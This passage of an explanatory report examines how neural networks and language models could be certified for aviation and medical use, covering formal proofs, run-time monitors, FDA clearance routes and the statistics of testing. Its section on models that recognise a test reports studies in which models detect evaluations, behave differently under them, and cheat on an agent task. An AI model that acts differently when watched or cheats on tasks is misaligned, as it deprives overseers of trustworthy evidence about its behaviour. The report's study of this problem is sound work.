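| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, never advise "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
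| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn | Proved for the one network checked |
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option | Proved for 1 network, broken by 35 |
| If the aircraft are far apart vertically and the last advice was a weak left turn, advise the same again or "clear of conflict" | Broken by the one network checked |
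| If the aircraft are far apart vertically, never advise a strong turn | No answer in the time allowed |

Reluplex proved four of the other five rules for every network checked. It proved the fifth for 41 of 45 networks and ran out of time on the rest. The 42 proofs of the first rule in the table took about eight hours in total, while proving a rule about distant intruders took 50 hours for a single network.

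The violations are as useful as the proofs because each comes with a specific input that engineers can examine. But even a complete set of proofs wouldn't show that the drone avoids collisions. Each rule covers a single piece of advice, whereas a collision depends on a series of advisories, how the drone responds to them, and how accurately its sensors locate the intruder. Reluplex also used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle invalidate a proof.

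Newer tools are much faster and can handle larger networks, but EASA says that formal methods currently appear limited to local evaluations, which check small variations around particular inputs. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such applications with confidence.

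This method is hard to scale to an LLM for two reasons. An LLM has billions of parameters, and the worst-case time for an exact proof grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The LLM also runs its network again for every token, so a proof about one step would cover only a small part of an answer.

Faster computers would not solve the second problem, which is stating the requirement in a form that a solver can check. For ACAS Xu, "straight ahead and approaching" translates into ranges for five numbers, and a forbidden answer is one of five options. Nobody knows how to translate "the summary leaves out nothing the pilot needs" in the same way. ACAS Xu is also unusually convenient because the original tables contain an answer for each situation. Most LLM applications have no such reference, and a developer who had one might not need the LLM.

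### A monitor and a certified fallback

Another approach is to assume that the network will sometimes be wrong and limit the harm it can do. A simple monitor checks the network in flight and hands control to a conventional fallback when it detects danger. Engineers call this run-time assurance, and ASTM International has published a standard for it, F3269. The developer can certify the monitor and the fallback by the usual methods, since both are ordinary software.

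Suppose a network flies a drone that must stay above 200 feet. The drone can descend at 20 feet a second, the fallback needs up to three seconds to stop a descent, and the altimeter can be wrong by 10 feet. The monitor then has to intervene at 270 feet. If it waited until 200 feet, the drone would break the limit even if the fallback worked correctly. Intervening earlier adds safety but interrupts the network more often when nothing is wrong.

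The monitor needs reliable sensors and must detect an approaching danger while the fallback can still deal with it. It can do this without information about how the network chose its path. An altitude limit is easy to monitor, but the runway detector is harder, because a monitor that could always tell whether the detector was right would itself be a better detector. The monitor can still compare the detector's output with the satellite position and an airport database. This would catch a motorway mistaken for a runway, but not a truck parked on the correct runway.

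ACAS Xu could use a similar arrangement. A developer could store the original table only for situations where the program had failed to prove that the network's advice was acceptable. The monitor would only need to check whether the current situation was one of them. This would save less memory, but the proofs wouldn't have to cover every situation.

EASA's guidance allows measures such as monitors when developers can't fully explain a network, but developers can't use these measures to reduce the assurance level of items within the machine-learning part of a system. For now, a monitor in Europe is therefore mainly an additional protection, and the developer still has to do the assurance work on the network.

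A monitor can also catch some of an LLM's mistakes. If an LLM suggests altitudes, conventional code can reject any that are too close to the ground. But it can't easily tell when the air traffic controller meant a safe altitude for another aircraft. To catch that error, the monitor would have to understand the conversation, which is what the LLM is used for.

### Language models in cockpits and air traffic control

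These methods work for networks that stay fixed after training and do one narrow task, where people can list the operating conditions and check the answers. The cruising altitude adviser meets all of these requirements, and the runway detector meets most of them. An LLM can stay fixed if the operator controls the copy in use, but its usual tasks meet few of the other requirements.

EASA lets developers who buy a model rely on the supplier's records for parts of the training evidence. If those records are inadequate, the developers have to produce the evidence themselves, which could be impossible when the supplier keeps the training data secret. EASA also asks developers to deactivate functions they don't use. A developer can instruct an LLM to discuss only weather, or filter its answers, but can't remove everything else it learned the way an engineer can disconnect a feature.

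*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026) tested how well LLMs extract the content of messages between controllers and pilots, and gave more weight to errors with worse consequences. Scores fell markedly for all the models with this weighting. They often identified the type of instruction correctly but got the runway or a restriction on movement wrong, even though the messages use standard phrases. If a system records "hold short of runway 27 left" as "hold short of runway 27 right", only one word is wrong, but the aircraft could end up in front of another one.

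The share of messages that the systems got entirely right fell to about a tenth when they had to rely on speech recognition. If a system heard "27 left" as "27 right", a monitor could check that runway 27 right exists, but not what the controller said. An average score would also hide much of this problem, since most words in a message matter less than the runway number.

Other researchers are trying more ambitious uses. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates language models for controlling air traffic, and *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026) evaluates them for assessing safety at airports without a control tower. This research falls far short of the evidence that EASA asks for even for a narrow image classifier.

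Regulators have not yet offered a route to approval for LLMs. EASA's 2024 concept paper left them to a later issue. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a third issue for comment, highlighting reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation in its announcement without mentioning LLMs. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) listed LLMs among the emerging technologies for discussion at its AI Days in Cologne. Visitors there could also see a cockpit aid from Kairós Aeroespacial, which the company, quoted by Ryan, says leaves the pilot as "the decision-maker" while helping crews compare options.

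An LLM would probably be easiest to defend as an extra check on a procedure that already works without it. For example, pilots repeat a controller's instructions over the radio, and the controller listens for mistakes. An LLM could compare the two messages and flag any mismatch while the controller kept listening. If the LLM missed an error, the controller could still catch it, as long as controllers didn't start relying on the LLM to do the checking.

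## Medical device review: comparison with earlier devices and life-cycle records

Aviation regulators do not yet have a route for approving language models. The FDA has three routes for medical devices, and in the most common one it mainly compares a new product with one already on sale. This can make it easier to get approval for a product containing a language model, provided the maker can find a similar enough product.

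### Intended use and risk class

A maker first has to establish whether its software is a medical device, which depends on its intended use. The FDA defines this as the general purpose that the people responsible for the product objectively intend. It considers how they design and sell the product as well as what they say about it, so a chatbot designed to diagnose patients may be a medical device even if its maker calls it "educational". Software for hospital administration or general wellness usually isn't a medical device, and neither are some tools that support doctors' decisions. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" by keeping to tasks such as administration.

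Devices fall into three classes. All must meet general requirements such as registration, truthful labelling and good manufacturing practice. Class I devices usually need nothing more. Class II devices may also have to meet special controls for their type, such as particular performance tests, and most need a 510(k) clearance. A Class III device normally needs premarket approval, which requires the maker to show that the device is safe and effective without relying on a comparison with an earlier device. A De Novo request, for a device with no predicate, also requires evidence that doesn't rely on such a comparison. If the FDA grants the request, makers of later devices can use that device as a predicate.

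Almost all AI medical devices go through the FDA's 510(k) route. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 691 devices that the FDA had listed as using AI between 1995 and 2023. Of these, 668 (96.7 per cent) used the 510(k) route, 20 used the De Novo route and 3 used premarket approval.

### Substantial equivalence

To get 510(k) clearance, the maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker's data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

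The maker doesn't have to show that patients do better with the device or that its results agree with those of other cleared devices. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (2026), a review of software that assesses plaque in the coronary arteries, warns that clearance establishes neither. Two cleared programs could therefore give a cardiologist different answers about the same artery.

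*Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023) explains that the choice of predicate determines the new product's classification, its special controls and the evidence it needs. The paper advises makers to consult the FDA early if it is unclear which predicate to use.

A predicate often has a predicate of its own. The FDA's standard clearance letter still refers to devices on sale before May 28, 1976, the date of the law behind the current system, because a chain of comparisons can lead back that far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) traced 155 AI devices that received 510(k) clearance in 2024 back one step, to 141 different primary predicates. Of those predicates, 50 had no machine learning, and 137 had themselves gone through a 510(k).

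Comparing a device that uses machine learning with a predicate that doesn't can be legitimate. Suppose a neural network outlines the heart on a scan, and its predicate is a program in which a technician drew the outline by hand. Both have the same purpose, and the FDA can ask for data showing that the network's outlines match those of experts. But the comparison with the predicate won't reveal problems that only the new device has, such as poor performance on scans from one brand of machine, so the reviewer has to think of those separately.

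Long chains could also let performance decline. If reviewers accepted a detection rate up to two percentage points below the predicate's as equivalent, the rate could fall from 90 to 80 per cent over five successive devices, even if each passed its own comparison. This risk is hypothetical, and a reviewer who looked further back than the predicate would notice the decline. But chains of AI devices can grow quickly. Among the 14 predicates that more than one device used in 2024, the median time from clearance to reuse was 1.4 years.

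### The records behind an application

FDA reviewers rely heavily on two international standards to judge how a maker built its software: IEC 62304 for the software life cycle and ISO 14971 for risk management. Neither is compulsory for US clearance, but the FDA recognises both and most makers follow them.

IEC 62304 divides software into three safety classes.

| Class | Worst harm a failure could cause | Main records |
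|---|---|---|
| A | No injury, or no unacceptable risk | Development plan, requirements, system tests, version control and fault reports |
| B | Non-serious injury | The same, plus the software's architecture and tests of its units and how they fit together |
| C | Death or serious injury | The same, plus a detailed design for each unit |

The maker has to assume that the software will fail and then work out what would happen, allowing for any safeguards outside the software, such as a mechanical stop on a pump. Even Class C is less demanding than the upper levels of DO-178C, since IEC 62304 sets no target for structural coverage. The standard also doesn't cover validation of the finished device, so a maker could follow it and still build something that doesn't help patients.

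A supplier's LLM falls under the standard's category of "software of unknown provenance", which covers components that the maker did not develop for the device or that lack adequate development records. The maker has to specify what it needs the component to do, record the version and, for Classes B and C, check the supplier's list of known faults. That check works well for a database because its supplier can describe a bug and the conditions that trigger it. An LLM supplier can warn that its model sometimes leaves things out of a summary, but can't identify the conditions that cause it to do so.

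ISO 14971 defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The maker lists the hazards that could arise from normal use and foreseeable misuse, estimates each risk and compares it with limits set by the maker in advance. If a risk is too high, the maker should try to design it out, then add protection such as an alarm, and rely on warnings last. The maker must also verify that each control works and keep collecting information after the device is on sale.

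FDA reviewers usually judge the resulting documents and do not run the software. They see the requirements, architecture, risk file, test results and list of unresolved faults. For higher-risk software, they also see the detailed design and the results of lower-level tests.

### Hazards of open-ended text

The risk process suits a conventional insulin calculator. These are some hypothetical entries from its hazard analysis.

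| Failure | Possible harm | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The patient types 300 instead of 30 | The dose goes up when the patient needs sugar | Ask the patient to confirm unusual readings |
| The phone loses its connection | The patient follows an old instruction | Hide instructions after they expire |
| The program confuses two strengths of insulin | An overdose | Store the strength with every dose and test each conversion |

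A careful team could produce a fairly complete list, because the calculator accepts only a few kinds of data and produces only a few kinds of instruction. Suppose instead that the product is an LLM that answers any question about diabetes. It might reassure someone with chest pain, recommend fasting to a person on a drug that makes fasting dangerous, or explain a dose correctly in words the patient misunderstands. A doctor would recognise each of these as foreseeable, but even after weeks of meetings the team could miss one that later harms someone.

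Defenders of ISO 14971 can reply that it has never required a list of every possible sentence. The team can work backwards from the harms, and "the patient takes too much insulin" covers thousands of bad answers. This is a sensible way to start, but the team must also show that its controls work. Ordinary tests can show that a separate program blocks any dose above the prescribed maximum, as they can for a bank's payment limits. But if the control is an instruction to the LLM never to discuss doses, the team can only try many conversations and see how often the instruction fails. The list of harms also grows as the product's purpose widens, and for a general medical chatbot it would include most of medicine.

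### Clinical evidence for cleared devices

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries by September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Most are for radiology. The 2025 benefit-risk study and Lunde's *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) show that the number of devices with clinical testing depends on what counts as testing. Lunde searched trial registries and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved up to December 5, 2025.

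| Type of evidence | Devices examined | Devices with it |
|---|---|---|
| Any details of a study in the FDA's public documents | 691 | 368 (53.3%) |
| A randomised trial in those documents | 691 | 6 (0.9%) |
| A link to a registered prospective trial | 1,357 | 34 (2.5%) |
| A study of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital | 1,357 | 3 (0.2%) |

Many of these devices don't need to meet the standard in the last row, though that row is the most striking. A program that reduces noise in an image can be useful without a trial showing that it saves lives. The first row has a different weakness, because a maker may have done a study that the public summary leaves out. Lunde also argues that the 510(k) process lets gaps in the evidence pass from one device to the next, which is a reasonable concern because most predicates were themselves cleared by comparison.

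Even the reported studies often provided limited evidence. In the benefit-risk study, the median sample size was 300, and of the 305 devices whose makers reported how they collected data, 252 relied only on past cases. If a tenth of 300 patients had the disease, a device that found 27 of the 30 cases would have a measured detection rate of 90 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73 to 98 per cent. Only 31 of the 691 summaries described participants' demographic characteristics, so doctors usually could not tell whether the people tested resembled their own patients.

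### Recalls

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found that 43 of 903 AI devices, or 4.8 per cent, had been recalled. The median time from authorisation to recall was 1.2 years. Only 13 of the 43 had a reported clinical performance study.

That looks low compared with the 53 per cent of devices with study details in the benefit-risk research. If the same share applied to all 903 devices, the recall rate would be about 2.7 per cent for devices with a reported study and 7.1 per cent for those without. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different samples and may have counted studies differently. But *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a cohort study, also found that missing information on clinical performance was among the factors most strongly associated with recall.

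Neither result shows that a clinical study would have prevented the recalls. Makers are more likely to skip such studies for some kinds of product, and those products may be recalled more often for other reasons. For example, a recall of a scanner with an AI feature might concern its motor. Large companies may also have more recalls because they sell more devices and have more staff looking for faults. It is therefore useful that *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the maker was publicly traded as well as whether it had clinically validated the device.

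The recall figures don't show whether the 510(k) is too lenient either. Most recalled devices had been cleared through it, but so had nearly all AI devices. A recall may also mean only that the maker corrected some software, and the 2026 study found few formal withdrawals from the market. But a low recall rate is weak evidence of safety, because a hospital will notice a crash much sooner than a slightly high rate of missed tumours.

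### UpDoc

UpDoc (2026), a Californian start-up, announced in June that it had FDA clearance for the first medical software to use "patient-facing large language models". The FDA had cleared the product, an insulin app also called UpDoc, on December 23, 2025, 85 days after receiving the application. The database entry, FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025), classifies it as a drug dose calculator, under a regulation named after calculators for lung function.

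UpDoc is a prescription product for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician enters a treatment plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms, and the app returns instructions computed from that plan.

The public FDA documents describe a "Conversation Service", which talks to the patient by voice or chat, and a separate "Clinical Service", but they do not mention a language model. *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, from the law firm Steptoe, explains that the LLM handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm works out the dose. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, reaches much the same view from the clearance documents and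 UpDoc's patents. It adds that the public documents do not identify the model, give its instructions or describe how the company validated it.

The predicate was d-Nav, an insulin calculator from Hygieia. UpDoc's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, compares the two.

| | d-Nav | UpDoc |
|---|---|---|
| How the patient enters data | Keypad or linked glucose meter | Keypad, linked device, chat or voice |
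| Symptoms | Not among the inputs | Can change the dose or lock the app |
| Largest single dose change | 20%, or just under 30% for some increases | Set by the clinician's plan, 20% by default |
| How often the dose can rise | Weekly at most | Every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin |

In the comparison, the LLM therefore counted as a new way of typing in data. As described, this was a fairly small change, and some of the other differences may matter as much. For example, if readings stayed high and every increase was 20 per cent, a dose of 10 units could reach about 17 units after 21 days of weekly increases, or about 36 units with an increase every three days. The clinician's maximum dose would limit this, and the clinician can choose a slower schedule.

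UpDoc tested the software, its cybersecurity and how well people could use it, but reported that "No clinical testing was performed." FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* marks clinical studies as "Not applicable" but describes a review of the software records, including links from intended use to software functions, a risk analysis and tests across "anticipated use scenarios". The reviewers also accepted studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks.

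UpDoc's founders had earlier run a randomised trial at Stanford of a voice assistant for managing insulin. According to Innolitics, that trial ended in December 2022, and UpDoc first made public claims about LLMs in January 2024. The trial is therefore some evidence for managing insulin by voice, but much weaker evidence about UpDoc's current conversation software.

A fixed dose formula removes the most obvious danger, an LLM that makes up a dose, but the formula can still receive the wrong facts. Suppose a patient says "sixty", which is dangerously low, and the Conversation Service records 160. The app might then fail to tell the patient to eat something sweet, and the high reading could raise the next dose. Averaging several readings would reduce the effect on the dose, but the patient still wouldn't get the warning. UpDoc locks if a patient reports a symptom that isn't in the treatment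 plan, but that protection similarly fails if the patient mentions feeling shaky in passing and the LLM doesn't record it.

Reading each value back to the patient would catch many such errors. UpDoc may do this, and the FDA may have seen detailed tests of the conversation software in the confidential application. An outside reviewer of this device would most want to know how often the software records a spoken reading or symptom correctly, but the public documents don't include that figure.

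It is also unclear whether the FDA regards UpDoc as a generative AI device. After the FDA published a discussion paper in August 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any generative AI devices. The Medical Futurist said there were none on September's list either. The reason may be the definition. The FDA's 2024 paper applies the term only to devices in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality", so a device whose LLM only fills in a form might not qualify. In June, Innolitics raised the possibility that UpDoc was announcing a newer clearance not yet in the public database, but the spokesperson's statement makes this less likely.

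UpDoc's clearance is good evidence that the 510(k) process can work for a tightly confined LLM. The comparison with d-Nav made sense because the two products calculate doses in much the same way, and the need for a predicate gave the company a reason to keep the LLM away from that calculation. Innolitics likewise advises other companies to put fixed clinical logic behind the conversation unless they want to make a De Novo request. UpDoc's announcement is more ambitious, describing agents that "complete tasks autonomously" for clinicians, including arranging laboratory tests. But the clearance covers insulin instructions within a plan that a clinician has set, so it would be a poor precedent for software that chose the treatment itself.

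### Other products built on large models

No other clearance clearly involves an LLM that talks to patients or writes medical text. The closest is probably DeepHealth's Chest XRay. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), it is built on a foundation model and received a 510(k) clearance in September. But it marks suspected abnormalities on an X-ray, so reviewers can compare its marks with radiologists' marks.

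Software that drafts radiology reports would be harder to assess by comparison with earlier devices. In June, Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reported that the FDA had given this designation to Aidoc's First Read, which writes preliminary reports on chest X-rays. A similar product received the same designation in November, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation gives a company more contact with the FDA and a faster review, but not permission to sell the product. A draft report can contain a false finding, omit a true one or describe one misleadingly, and the older detection programs are an incomplete guide to those errors.

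The FDA is also testing a way to postpone the comparison with earlier devices. Its TEMPO pilot exempts some digital health products from premarket authorisation while their makers collect data from real use, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent. The pilot could produce better evidence about actual conversations than a laboratory test would, but the first patients use the product before the FDA has reviewed that evidence.

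### The European rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, has no direct counterpart to the 510(k). Every device needs a clinical evaluation. A maker can use clinical data from an equivalent device, but it has to show close technical, biological and clinical similarity. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is usually in Class IIa or higher, so a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, has to assess it. An app like UpDoc would probably face more questions about clinical evidence in Europe, but its maker would have the same difficulty listing what a less confined LLM might output.

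The EU's AI Act adds a second set of requirements for makers of devices with high-risk AI, covering matters such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight. AI in a device is high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment and the AI is either the device itself or a safety component of it. Much of the second set overlaps with existing device rules on risk management and technical documentation, and the Act lets a notified body check both sets together.

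These duties were originally due to apply from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest. In December it proposed a larger change, moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The Commission could then add AI requirements through the device rules. This would spare makers some duplicate paperwork but leave more of the detail to later decisions. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU have to agree before the change becomes law, so until then makers have to plan for both sets of rules.

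## Testing systems whose inputs cannot be listed

A company can test its medical chatbot by asking it thousands of questions and counting the harmful answers, even if it can't list them all in advance. This doesn't require access to the model's design, so testing is often the best evidence a company can collect about a supplier's LLM. The results justify more confidence when the company runs more tests and the tests more closely resemble real use.

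### What a clean set of tests can show

Suppose an app passes n tests in a row. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero, because the tests may have missed the questions it gets wrong. If the tests are independent, the chance of passing all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

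Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95 per cent confidence, 150 tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 2 per cent, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 1 in 1,000. If one test fails, the developer needs about 4,700 tests in total to support the 1 in 1,000 claim. Rerunning the same 3,000 questions after a fix may no longer be a fair test, as with EASA's final test data.

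An upper limit of 1 failure in 1,000 is useful for many products, but it is an average across all users, and a small group may fare much worse. If 1 per cent of an app's users are pregnant, a random sample of 3,000 questions will include only about 30 from them. Thirty answers without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate for pregnant users is below about 1 in 10. Even an overall rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high for a very popular product, since an app with a million conversations a day could then fail in 1,000 of them.

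Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years, and a fleet of a thousand would need about 340. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nobody could establish such a low rate by testing. Littlewood and Strigini agreed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They also showed that if all we know about a program is that it has run for a thousand hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running another thousand without failing.

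Avionics developers therefore rely on requirements, traceability and reviews as well as tests. Developers of LLM-based systems have much less of this other evidence, so their assurance arguments have to rely more on tests.

### Repeating the same question

An LLM's answers to the same question can vary, so testers often ask each question several times, which is a good way to find inconsistency. If a question produces a dangerous answer one time in ten, a single attempt will usually miss it, but ten attempts have a 65 per cent chance of catching it.

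Repeats add much less to an estimate of the overall failure rate, because answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 prompts 10 times each, and the correlation between results for the same prompt is 0.8. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent trials that would be worth about as much:

10,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 1,220

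With no failures, these results support a failure rate of at most about 1 in 400. Counting all 10,000 runs as independent would give about 1 in 3,300. The correlation between runs shows up only when some answers fail, so the tester has to estimate it from other tests. Prompts that an LLM generates by rewording a few originals cause a similar problem, even though no two are identical.

### Attackers and leaked questions

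The rule of three assumes that tests resemble a random sample of real use. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary patients asking about insulin, but attackers deliberately search for inputs that make the system fail. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working, 3,000 attempts give an attacker a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The same figures looked reassuring in the developer's test report. An attacker who finds a successful wording can also reuse it and share it.

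Companies can hire testers to imitate attackers, a practice called red teaming. A successful attack gives the developer a specific problem to fix, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that the system is secure, because a more skilled or patient attacker might have succeeded.

Public test questions create a different problem, called contamination, because an LLM's training data can include the questions and their answers. Suppose a model can answer 70 per cent of unfamiliar questions, but has memorised 300 of the 1,000 in a public exam. It will get those 300 right, plus 490 of the other 700, for a score of 79 per cent. No one can tell from that score alone how much of it comes from memorisation. Searching the training data for the questions would help, but suppliers often keep those data secret, and a search for exact matches would miss reworded copies.

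A device maker can write new test questions or use private hospital records, but it has to keep them out of later training data. That takes some care if it sends them to a model on the supplier's computers. Even a secret set of questions may be a poor guide to a device's behaviour in a clinic. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA regards tests on past cases and fixed benchmarks as a useful baseline but says they are not designed to predict behaviour in changing, real-world conditions.

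### Models that recognise a test

Some LLMs can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Conventional software can do this too, as when Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions during official tests. But Volkswagen's engineers had to program that behaviour, whereas an LLM can learn it in training without anyone intending it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether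 it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

That figure is less decisive than it looks, because a model might raise the same possibility in most real conversations, or raise it and then answer just as it would have anyway. Someone relying on a test result mainly needs to know whether the model's behaviour changes.

Anthropic's audits suggest that a model's awareness of being tested sometimes affects its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's finding that this awareness was connected to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic based this finding on readings of the model's internal activity as well as its text. As cheema complains, the company gave little or no estimate of whether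 the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 could complete a task by cheating. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent after the researcher added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The experiment used one artificial task, and the researcher calls the work very tentative.

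Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compares how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six succeeded less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured substantially raised its success rate if the description was correct and substantially lowered it if the description was wrong. This may help explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

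More realistic tests reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that four earlier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, did little better than chance at telling the institute's most realistic tests from real use. Newer models may be better at it, so testers will have to keep checking whether models can tell the difference. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment and the monitoring of real use alongside the company's fixed tests. A hospital could go further by running a new tool on live cases and hiding its answers from staff until someone has graded them. For the model, such a test would be almost identical to normal work.

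These studies mostly concern agents doing office or programming work, so they are indirect evidence about medical products. But a device maker should worry if its test prompts read like exam questions, because patients rarely write that way.

### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA asked the public how it should evaluate medical devices that use generative AI. Digital Health Insights quotes the agency as acknowledging that methods developed for "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit these devices. The acknowledgement is significant because the FDA's premarket reviews rely heavily on test records.

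The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance. On its page for the paper, the FDA says that the paper proposes no change of policy and sets no expectations for evidence in future applications. The agency also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to adopt the approaches it discusses. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to the law firm Covington. Its *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and took years to follow it with its main guidance.

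The FDA starts with a grid for assessing risk. One axis is how independently a function acts, and the other is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The table lists the four levels of independence as Innolitics describes them, with hypothetical examples from diabetes care.

| What the function does | Limited consequence if wrong | Severe consequence if wrong |
|---|---|---|
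| Gives information without directing action | Explains what a routine blood test measures | Lists possible causes of chest pain |
| Gives information that directs action | Suggests a time of day for a routine reading | Tells the patient to take more insulin |
| Acts under supervision | Drafts an order for test strips, which a nurse approves | Prepares a change to an insulin pump, which a doctor approves |
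| Acts autonomously | Books a routine check-up | Changes the pump's settings itself |

The OCC's tiers for banks, published less than three months later, similarly consider both the consequences and the authority a bank hands over. Under the FDA's approach, the evidence a maker needs would also depend on where a product falls on the grid, not on whether it contains an LLM.

Covington notes that the FDA doesn't explain how much evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to the existing Classes I, II and III, and doesn't settle which products are medical devices. Two companies could therefore agree on where a chatbot belongs in the grid and still plan very different amounts of testing.

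The FDA suggests assessing a device's competency before it is marketed, an idea it took from the way physicians train and qualify. The maker would begin with benchmarking, a large number of tests done without patients. According to Innolitics, these would cover ten elements and use the configuration that the maker intends to deploy. The configuration matters because the instructions, data sources and filters around an LLM can change its answers as much as a different model would. The maker would then carry out clinical confirmation to check that the device performs as intended in medical use.

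Covington sees no sign of a separate standard of proof for generative AI. Device makers are familiar with performance tests, clinical validation and monitoring, but the firm expects these to be harder to apply to generative AI. The FDA asks whether agents need extra evaluation and oversight, and whether model suppliers should be able to submit information directly to the agency.

### The comparison with doctors

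Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) led with a comparison between devices and physicians. The comparison is apt because nobody can list everything a patient might say to a doctor or trace a diagnosis to particular brain cells. Medical boards still regulate doctors by combining exams with years of supervised practice and the power to revoke a licence. Software is easier to examine in some ways, since it can answer 10,000 questions overnight and a fixed copy can retake the exam under the same conditions.

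The comparison is weakest where examiners treat an exam as evidence of abilities it doesn't test. Someone who passes a medical exam can almost certainly also recognise a joke, notice when a patient looks frightened and say "I don't know", so examiners can assume these abilities. An LLM can answer a difficult question about kidney disease and then misread a simple sentence with two negatives. A good score therefore supports fewer conclusions about how an LLM will handle untested situations than the same score would for a person.

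Scale also matters. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day on 220 days a year and makes a serious mistake with 1 in 1,000 will make about four such mistakes a year. An app with the same error rate and a million conversations a day would make that many every six minutes. Doctors also have different blind spots, so a colleague may catch an error, while every copy of the app has the same blind spots.

Supervised practice is probably the most useful part of medical training to copy. Junior doctors take on more as senior doctors see them do good work, and a device could similarly begin by writing drafts that a clinician checks. But a hospital can judge a junior doctor partly by asking for reasons. An LLM's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so a supervisor would have to rely more on checking the answers.

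### When the model passes and its users fail

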